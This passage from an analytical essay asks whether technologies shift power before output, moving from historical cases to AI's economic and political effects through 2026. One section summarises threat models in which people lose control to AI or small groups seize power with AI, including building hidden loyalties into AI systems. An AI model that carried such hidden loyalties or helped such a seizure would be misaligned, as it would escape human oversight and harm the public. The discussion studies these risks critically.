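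The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is useful only in hindsight, because nobody can say in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make a fair guess, for example by counting how many fields of invention have patents that mention a technology. Drezner also points out that, if Ding is right, the process that changes the ranking of great powers begins decades before the ranking changes. This brings Ding closer to Kokotajlo than he first appears. GDP would still rise before power shifted, but by the time it rose, the slower country might have little chance of catching up. Ding and Kokotajlo still differ on what people could do in the meantime, since Ding thinks a government can keep improving its position by training more engineers.

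### Did strong states come before new technology?

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed the book, ask whether the spread of technology follows a state's ambitions instead of driving them. If it does, power might shift before output rises without the technology having caused the shift. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, similarly argues that influence runs in both directions.

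The most detailed evidence comes from American post offices. Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson (2016), in *State Capacity and American Technology*, counted the post offices in each county in thirteen years between 1804 and 1899 and compared them with the number of patents that residents later received. Postmasters made up 69% of federal civilian employees in 1816 and 79% in 1841, so a post office was often the only sign of the federal government in a county. A post office could help inventors by bringing news of other people's ideas, and inventors could send in patent applications free of postage. It also usually came with other state services, such as courts that would protect property.

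The study estimates

log(1 + patents) = β₁ log(1 + post offices at the previous count) + … + β₄ log(1 + post offices four counts earlier) + county effect + year effect + controls

Among 935 counties that existed by 1830, the most recent count made no difference to patents, and the earlier ones mattered increasingly. The coefficients are −0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.13. The fourth count was taken between 24 and 36 years before the patents, so any benefit took a generation to appear. Adding the coefficients gives about 0.24. A county's first post office raises the term in brackets from 1 to 2, which eventually adds

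e^(0.24 × ln 2) − 1 ≈ 0.18 patents

in each year of the data for a county that had none. For an average county, which had about 20 post offices and 6 patents, one more post office adds about 0.08 patents, or a little over 1%.

Post offices might have followed clever or prosperous people. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this by checking whether a county's patents were correlated with post offices that opened at the same time or later. They were not, which makes it unlikely that patenting brought in post offices. The government also opened some offices ahead of settlement, including in Oklahoma when its counties were still known by letters.

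The researchers do not claim to have proved causation. When they allow for differences between counties in literacy, slavery, farm values and manufacturing, the estimated effect of a first post office falls from 0.18 patents to 0.05, so more than two thirds of the original relationship may reflect the kind of county that got one. The timing of the effect also depends on the statistical method. In a model designed for counts, the most recent post offices matter but the oldest do not. Post offices also made it easier to apply for patents, so some of the increase may reflect more applications rather than more invention. The study therefore moderately supports the idea that a state's reach encouraged invention, but it has no data on output.

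A similar pattern may hold between states. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, followed twenty technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. They argue that established industries usually persuade governments to obstruct new technologies, but a government that fears its rivals has a reason to overrule those industries. Stalin, for example, said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under.

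The data include more than 90,000 observations of technology but only one value a year for the concentration of world power. Anything else that changed worldwide at the same time, such as trade or the cost of travel, could produce a similar pattern. Still, the explanation fits the earlier history. European rulers competed with each other when they adopted gunpowder, and the balance between rulers and clergy helped determine how soon people in Europe and the Ottoman Empire could use the printing press.

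### Technologies that raised output without shifting power

The six technologies in the table are famous, some partly because they changed who held power. This makes power shifts look more common than they are. Suppose fifty technologies each raise output noticeably and ten of them also shift power. If historians of technology and politics write mainly about those ten, a reader will conclude that major technologies always shift power, when only one in five does. Selection matters less for judging whether power or output changed first among technologies that did shift power, though people may be more likely to repeat stories of early, dramatic shifts.

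Hybrid corn is a good example of what such histories leave out. Breeders produced it by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more grain per acre than ordinary corn. In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches found that Iowa farmers went from planting hybrids on a tenth of their corn land to nine tenths in about four years. Drezner and colleagues cite this study on how long new technologies take to spread. Farmers in the South took much longer, partly because breeders had to develop suitable varieties for each region. By 1960 nearly all American corn was hybrid.

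Hybrid seed could easily have given someone power over farmers, because grain from a hybrid crop makes poor seed and farmers had to buy new seed every year instead of saving their own. But state universities and the Department of Agriculture bred many of the parent lines and released them to anyone, and many small firms sold seed. No company could set terms for farmers as Western Union could for newspapers. The seed industry became concentrated only decades later. In the meantime, farmers and people who ate meat from corn-fed animals gained, and nobody clearly lost the ability to make others comply.

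Tractors, which are on Milner and Solstad's list, are a less clear case because they seem to have shifted power on Southern cotton plantations but not in Congress. They replaced horses and much of the labour on farms, and the share of Americans living on farms fell from about a third in 1910 to about a twentieth in 1970. Farmers nevertheless kept the federal price supports that Congress had introduced in 1933. In the South, landowners with tractors could do without their tenants, who lost their homes as well as their work.

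### How technologies moved power

The cases show three mechanisms, which work at different speeds. The first is that easier monitoring gives more power to the people at the centre of an organization. The strongest evidence is the randomized trial of payment cards in India, followed by the studies of American federal offices and Swedish school inspectors. In an earlier version of their study, from 2023, Mastrorocco and Teso used the spread of telegraph lines as well as railroads and found that easier communication with Washington was also associated with more federal staff and lower turnover.

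Monitoring tends to raise power and output together. The published version of Mastrorocco and Teso's study mentions two comparable findings for private firms. Companies invested more in a plant when the journey from headquarters became shorter, and owners expanded their firms when they were better able to monitor their workers. If a technology lets an owner run a larger business and a government run a larger tax service, there is no obvious reason for either effect to come first.

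Control of a bottleneck gives power more slowly. Western Union, the utility holding companies, Microsoft and Google each controlled something that people could not easily do without. So did the United States when it put pressure on SWIFT, the bank messaging network. A bottleneck gives little power until people depend on it, and they come to depend on it because it is useful. This is why the productivity gain came first in each of these industries. But an industry can be so small that national statistics miss the gain, as they did with the telegraph.

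Printing, railways and mobile internet also made it easier for opponents of those in power to organize, sometimes very quickly. Luther's publications were circulating widely within three years of the Ninety-five Theses, and the risk of separatism rose as soon as a region got its first railway. But the people who organized often did not gain power. German princes took most of the monasteries' wealth in many places where reformers had wanted it for schools and the poor, and few separatists won a state. The Chinese governors who used the telegraph to coordinate their refusal in 1900 did better, probably because they already had troops and revenue.

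### When power moved early

Power shifted early when a technology needed only a few users to have an effect. A few hundred printers and a literate minority in the towns could spread the Reformation, whereas electricity raised manufacturing productivity only after thousands of firms had redesigned their factories. In the most extreme case, nuclear weapons changed relations between states as soon as one government had them in 1945, more than a decade before the first large nuclear power stations supplied electricity. But a technology that needs few users does not always shift power. Only a small number of merchants had to use the Atlantic cable for it to improve the cotton trade, and it gave them better information but no control over anyone.

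Governments gained more from information where a single central authority could act on it. The US Treasury could remove a dishonest customs collector, and the Swedish ministry could shame a parish in an annual report. In China, the telegraph brought the court faster news but did not make provincial governors obey, because they controlled much of the army and the money. London could reach the viceroy of India by cable in 1878 but still failed to stop him from sending a mission to Afghanistan.

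Power also moved before output where there was existing wealth to take. The ruler of Hesse could collect rent from monastery land without anyone growing more grain on it, and Spain could take silver from Mexico and Peru without becoming more productive at home. Companies that sold a service usually couldn't gain power until customers wanted it.

Finally, rivals had to be unable to copy the advantage or block it. Germany could not replace its Atlantic cables during the First World War, but seed firms in Iowa could all obtain the same parent lines. Governments that censored the internet avoided the fall in approval that followed 3G elsewhere. These conditions come from the same cases they explain, so they can only be tested on other technologies. Shipping containers, antibiotics and the telephone would be good places to start, because economists have records of who adopted them and when, and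 because nobody would select them for dramatic political effects.

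## Artificial intelligence up to December 2026

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Grain prices in Buffalo had begun to move with New York's four years after the first American telegraph line opened, but almost every factory still ran on shafts and belts four years after Edison began selling electric power. For the firms that use it, AI has so far been closer to electricity than to the telegraph. Its suppliers, however, are spending so much on equipment that the investment alone affects American GDP.

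### Spending on data centres

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economist James Hamilton puts the average since 1947 at 3.1% in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending.

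Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, raise GDP while companies are building them, whether or not anyone benefits later. If a company spends $100 million on one, paying American builders $40 million and buying $60 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the imports, and GDP rises by $40 million. Any productivity gain comes later, mostly in the businesses that rent the servers, such as law offices and shops, if they produce more per hour.

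In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Each category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate, much as in growth accounting.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. If that investment made up 1% of GDP, it would have added about 0.37 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. Trade figures do not separate servers from home laptops, so Soto and his colleagues count only a share of imported computers as investment. If the country imported $60 of capital goods for every $40 of consumer goods, that share would be 60%.

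Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters:

| Percentage points, annual rate | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution of AI | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GDP growth | 0.2 | 2.1 |

AI therefore accounted for about a third of growth in early 2026. Its share was about 70% in the previous quarter, even though it added much less, because the economy barely grew. Larger estimates often result from not subtracting imports. The ING economist James Knightley estimates that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth in the year to mid-2026 before subtracting imports, or 44% counting only computers and software.

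In the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to the economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026). He doesn't count the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more American labour, so AI's net contribution was probably positive but small. All these estimates also include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI.

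AI may have affected GDP more through the stock market. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that rising wealth explains about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. That would be roughly 0.7 points of GDP growth, though only part of the new wealth came from AI shares. The economist Dean Baker, however, argues that AI is crowding out other investment. He reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

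### Productivity in the rest of the economy

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to official figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide, because the rate was 1.4% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) and 5.2% a year earlier. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour grew 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

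The bureau calculated these figures before the revision that raised the level of GDP by about 0.2%. If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, growth over the year would be about 2.4%.

Both figures are close to normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average productivity growth at 2.1% a year since 1947 and 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, which is faster than in the previous decade but slower than the 3.2% a year of the computer boom. The recent average includes three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) point to strong spending combined with weak hiring, which slows the growth of hours worked.

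If AI were driving the recovery, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries whose work AI can do best. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries (finance, information and professional services) than in construction or hotels, but the gap has been fairly steady over time, which suggests it mostly reflects older differences between the industries. Soto and colleagues conclude that the United States is in a "buildout phase".

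Official figures may also miss some of the gain because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain in their work on the J-curve, they leave out spending on training and reorganization. This omission distorts the figures most when investment grows much faster than the existing stock, as investment in computers is doing now. But nobody has measured that spending for AI, so it is not known whether there is a hidden gain or how large it is.

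### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of them and verified their identities. On average, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

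The 69% is much higher than the 18% that the US Census Bureau found in December 2025. Surveys define AI use differently and reach different firms, and recent adoption estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Even 18% would be rapid adoption for a technology three years old. But a firm where a few people draft emails with a chatbot counts as a user, just as a mill with one electric motor turning its old shafts would have counted as electrified.

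The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%. The American figure is 0.75 points a year, about the same annual contribution as information technology made between 1974 and 1995. If they are right, AI's effect would show in productivity statistics by 2028, though a small acceleration could be hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

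American finance chiefs were more positive about the effects so far. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives at about the same time. On average, they said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The gains calculated from their answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment were smaller, at about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% elsewhere.

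They attribute the difference to delay, since better work may take time to bring in more revenue. People who have paid for AI may also overrate it. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Later tools are much more capable than those of early 2025, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. The calculated figures deserve more weight, though they still depend on what executives believe AI did.

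### Advantage inside organizations

Experiments show much larger gains on particular tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the newest and least skilled improved most. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product-development problems, and individuals with AI did as well as teams of two without it.

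If AI lets one person do a team's work, a firm with AI has an organizational advantage over one without it. But a task is only part of a job. If drafting fills a quarter of a lawyer's week and AI halves the time it takes, the lawyer saves an eighth of the week, and the firm gains only if clients bring more work or it needs fewer lawyers. This may be why Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Danish workplaces as of 2024.

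Evidence that AI helps some firms pull ahead of others comes mainly from an earlier generation of the technology. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) measured American firms' investment in AI between 2010 and 2018 by counting employees whose résumés showed AI skills. An increase in a firm's AI workforce that was larger by one standard deviation was associated with additional growth of about 20% in sales and 18% in employment over the eight years. This growth was concentrated in firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

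Firms that were about to grow may have hired AI specialists in preparation. To account for this, Babina and her co-authors used each firm's hiring links to universities that were strong in AI research before the boom. Firms with these links found it easier to recruit specialists when demand for them rose. The results held up, but the test could still mislead if these firms had other advantages, such as better engineers in general.

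Sales and employment grew almost equally, so sales per worker hardly changed. Babina and colleagues trace the growth to new products rather than cheaper production. AI gave firms a larger share of the market without raising their measured productivity, so a forecaster relying on productivity figures would have missed the change. This is the best evidence so far that AI can affect competition between firms before it affects measured efficiency.

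The pattern may not hold for generative AI. In 2015 a firm needed scarce specialists to build its own system, while in 2026 a small firm can rent roughly the same model as a large one. Generative AI is therefore closer to hybrid corn, which any farmer could buy, and advantages that competitors can buy tend not to last. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, small firms that invested in AI spent somewhat more per employee than large ones. These small firms expected to add a few workers because of AI, while large firms expected to cut some.

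Large firms do far more to adapt AI to their own needs. The median firm in that survey planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions, while the average was $8.3 million because a few very large firms also bought hardware and developed their own tools. Whether AI creates another generation of superstar firms probably depends on whether those tools give the largest firms a lead that their rivals can't copy. The histories of electricity and computers suggest such a lead would take years to appear.

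### The government and the AI companies

The clearest shift in power connected with generative AI took place in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic, a leading US AI developer, withdraw its two most advanced models. The department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

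An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a licence, but Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

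Formal licensing systems usually publish their conditions and let applicants appeal against a refusal. As of early November, officials would not release details of the administration's AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). This arguably gives the government more power over the companies than an ordinary licence would, since a company can't show that it has met conditions it hasn't seen.

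By the definitions used for earlier technologies, this was a shift in institutional power: the federal executive gained power and AI developers lost it. The shift may be temporary. The government relied on its existing legal powers over exports, it restored the models within three weeks, and a court or a later administration could limit the practice. The companies were also willing to comply, so we know little about what would happen if one refused.

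The government intervened in AI before any developer had much power over its customers. By contrast, Congress regulated the railroads about 17 years after they had clearly gained power over shippers, and it regulated the electricity holding companies eight years after the Federal Trade Commission reported on their control. In AI, officials were apparently more worried about what the models could do than about the size of the companies.

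### Maven and the war in Iran

AI may also have given the American military an advantage over other states. Its Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to find and rank potential targets. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 with Google's help. Google withdrew after employees protested, but the project continued, and the software company Palantir later became its main supplier.

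In the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

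Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

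It is therefore uncertain whether AI contributed to the worst known error of the campaign, and AI's military value is also uncertain. A count of targets measures how fast an army can strike, not whether it chose the right targets or whether the strikes achieved anything. Stephen Biddle's argument about the Gulf War of 1991 may also apply here, since a technology can look decisive against a weaker opponent. A fair test would compare campaigns with and without Maven against similar enemies, but no such comparison exists.

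Amodei's answer also shows the limits of AI companies' power. A supplier that cannot find out how a customer used its product can hardly enforce its rules about that use. The US Treasury had similar difficulty with monitoring in the 1820s.

### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI has strengthened a government comes from facial recognition, an older kind of AI that compares a face on camera with a database of known people. Chinese police forces bought a great deal of it in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) combined records of nearly three million government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 protests and other episodes of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

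It is harder to establish whether facial recognition reduced unrest, because governments buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used changes in the weather, which affect how common protests are. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest in places that had previously bought little of the technology, but increased it less in places that had bought more. This pattern could arise without facial recognition only if local officials were buying other effective kinds of policing at the same time, which is possible because police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

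The firms that won the contracts went on to develop more software, for both governments and commercial customers, and were more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI helps keep the regime in power while the regime's purchases help the AI industry innovate. Local governments thus gained power at about the same time as their suppliers increased their output. No one has found an effect of these purchases on China's GDP, of which facial recognition would be a small part.

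### Three readings of the evidence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's use of those products. These stages move at different speeds, and the speed of use depends on how fast organizations, laws and habits change. They particularly doubt that hospitals or courts will hand over important decisions to AI quickly. They regard inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power as serious risks, and they oppose attempts to restrict powerful models to a few organizations because that would itself concentrate power.

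The productivity figures so far fit this reading, as does the finding that most firms use AI without much effect. The reading would be in doubt if, within two or three years, productivity grew much faster in the most exposed industries than in the rest, especially in heavily regulated work, or if AI systems ran whole departments in firms that had done little to reorganize. Rapid progress on tests of AI ability would not count against it, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect ability to improve much faster than use spreads.

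In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers, so both have had to take some account of what people want. As AI replaces people in these roles, that pressure weakens. A state that earned most of its revenue from taxing data centres could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Each step might look sensible, because an organization that kept relying on people would lose to competitors that didn't.

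On this account, power would move roughly as fast as AI replaces human work, so changes in output and labour's share of income should give some warning. Labour's share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. In the third quarter of 2026, unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% while economy-wide prices rose at about 2.2%. Labour's share of business income therefore fell at an annual rate of about 3%, which over one quarter would take it from, say, 56% to 55.6%. Weak hiring could easily explain such a small change, and the fall in labour's share that Autor and colleagues studied began long before generative AI.

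The theory would look wrong if AI took over a large part of paid work and people still kept their share of income and their influence on government, perhaps through taxes on AI or wider ownership of it. AI still does little of the work in 2026, so Kulveit and colleagues would also expect little change in people's income share or influence so far, and its absence can't yet count for or against them.

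Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a small group within a government or an AI company could deliberately use AI to take power. Coups have always required soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI systems that could replace them would remove this check. They identify three dangers: leaders could deploy AI workers loyal only to themselves, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems other people rely on, and a few people could have sole access to the most powerful abilities.

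Of the three accounts, this is the only one in which power could clearly move before output, so it is closest to Kokotajlo's view. Evidence against it would include independent inspectors regularly checking advanced systems for hidden loyalties, several rival organizations consistently having comparable systems, and governments still needing the consent of many people to use force. A long period without a coup would be weaker evidence, since AI systems can't yet replace an army.

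The licensing dispute of June 2026 has opposing implications for this account. Government access to new models before release makes it harder for a company to hide a dangerous ability, but it also gives officials up to 30 days in which they and the developer may be the only people with access to a model. It therefore matters who may use the model during that period and for what purpose, which the government has not explained.

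### Who has gained power so far

AI companies have gained a great deal of money and attention, but they have not yet shown much institutional power. Western Union and the utility holding companies could dictate terms because their customers had no alternative. Several companies sell AI models of similar quality, and a firm whose staff use AI for an hour or two a week could manage without any of them. Microsoft and the internet platforms took years to gain their power, so AI companies could still become more powerful, particularly if firms rebuild their work around one supplier's system.

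Governments have gained more. The US government made one of the most advanced AI companies withdraw its best products, and Chinese local governments became better at preventing protest. AI did not create the underlying power in either case, since American officials used existing export laws and the Chinese police were already strong. The payment cards in India and the railroads in America similarly strengthened governments that had the means to act on what they learned. AI has also become important enough that governments want to control who supplies it, which is a change even if the laws are old.

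The gains in power therefore came before any national productivity gain that economists can attribute to AI. Some economic gains had already appeared, though. Customer-support agents were working faster, data centres were adding to GDP, and the Chinese suppliers were selling a useful product. In most of the earlier cases, too, the first gains in the industry came before the shift in power. This conclusion could still change if the government abandons its control over releases or if the next revisions show that productivity rose faster than current estimates show.

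## Which early indicators forecasters should track

There was no sign in GDP figures that the Commerce Department would make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, so forecasters need other indicators to anticipate larger shifts in power. A good indicator moves before GDP does, is published regularly, and is one that few companies or governments could fake. A company can easily announce that AI has transformed its work, but it would struggle to fake the electricity supply of a large data centre. The indicator should also have risen before past shifts in power and stayed flat for technologies like hybrid corn that barely changed who held power.

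Some simple arithmetic shows why this last test matters. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance that AI will cause a large and lasting shift in power before national productivity visibly rises. Those are odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that a certain sign would appear in 60% of the futures where power shifts first and in 30% of the others. If the sign appears:

new odds = old odds × (0.60 ÷ 0.30) = 1/3 × 2 = 2/3

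Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 25% chance, and an early sign appears in 60% of futures where the outcome happens and 30% of futures where it doesn't. Seeing the sign doubles the odds from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance. If the forecaster looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the odds are multiplied by 0.40 ÷ 0.70, and the chance falls to 16%. A sign that is equally common in both kinds of future leaves the chance at 25%, however dramatic it is. The 60% and 30% are only illustrations, since six historical technologies are too few to estimate such rates.

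### Shares of computing power

The number of American companies generating electricity fell by 63% in the 1920s, so anyone counting them could have seen the holding companies gaining control. The closest equivalent in AI is to track who owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI had earlier put the 2024 figure at about 60%, so better data moved the starting point by about three points, a large revision compared with the measured rise of eight.

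Ownership also hides two of the most important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the cloud company's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two together probably used 15 to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The article illustrates what could happen if they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world total:

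share after *n* years = 20% × 1.33ⁿ

That gives about 41% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. They would pass half in early 2029.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this sooner. Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports his forecast that the two companies will control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt, so in his view their half of the new chips would outperform everything already installed. Recent spending is consistent with fast growth. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

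A rented share of computing can change hands quickly, however. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, which moved about 300,000 chips' worth of capacity from one developer to another without any new construction.

### Efficiency at AI research

A developer that wastes less computing power gets more value from it. American electric utilities set a precedent in the 1910s, when they learned to generate power much more efficiently, before most of the holding companies existed.

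*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models do AI research. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems, on topics such as choosing training data and training language models. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human researchers, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If the best human needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

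The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the human attempts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The leading models would reach ten times the human standard in spring 2027 at the new rate, or in early 2029 at the old one.

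Faster doubling could change forecasts substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which projects when AI will surpass people, the chance that better research judgement alone would produce ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because real AI research uses far more chips and its results are harder to score.

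The acceleration also shows up only in speed. The quality of the models' final results has doubled steadily, about every 14.6 months. None of the 540 results that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, although none of the human results did either. Efficiency fell by roughly half when they hid the scoring method from two models, but they tried this on only four problems and the drop could be chance.

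Choosing what to study is harder for AI than designing the study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published but mostly fail to pick better questions.

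Jaffe and Sherburn keep their problems secret so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the score hard to fake, but also hard for outsiders to check.

### The gap between internal and released models

Anyone who can pay for Opus 5.5 can use it, so its skill gives no single organization a lead. A lead comes from having a model that others can't use. British codebreakers had this kind of advantage in 1917, when they could read German telegrams without Germany knowing.

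GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company described the model in its *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, became generally available on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview.

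In days, the gap has shrunk by nearly half since GPT-4. But models now improve faster, so a shorter delay can be worth more. If internal models follow the trend that Jaffe and Sherburn found in released ones, the gain in research efficiency during each delay is:

GPT-4: 2^(6.4 months ÷ 14 months) ≈ 1.4 times

Claude Fable 5: 2^(3.5 months ÷ 3 months) ≈ 2.2 times

This comparison is rough because the efficiency of both internal models in the months before release is unknown. Still, it suggests that forecasters should measure the gap in ability as well as in days.

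Companies have good reason to widen the gap between the models they use internally and those they release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise gives them an advantage too valuable to pass up. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

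The lead may also come from access rather than from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several models that companies released only to selected organizations in the first five months of 2026.

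Rivals can erase a developer's lead by copying its work. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Adding the 3.5 months before Fable 5's release suggests that a leading developer has an ability seven or eight months before everyone else does.

The delay between a company's first internal use of a model and its public release is the easiest of the indicators to fake, because outsiders usually learn when internal use began only if the company tells them. A long delay may also reflect caution. OpenAI said it spent the six months before GPT-4's release on safety research and testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders also need to know how far a company has automated its own AI research and what controls it has, whether or not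 the public can use the same model.

### Contests of persuasion

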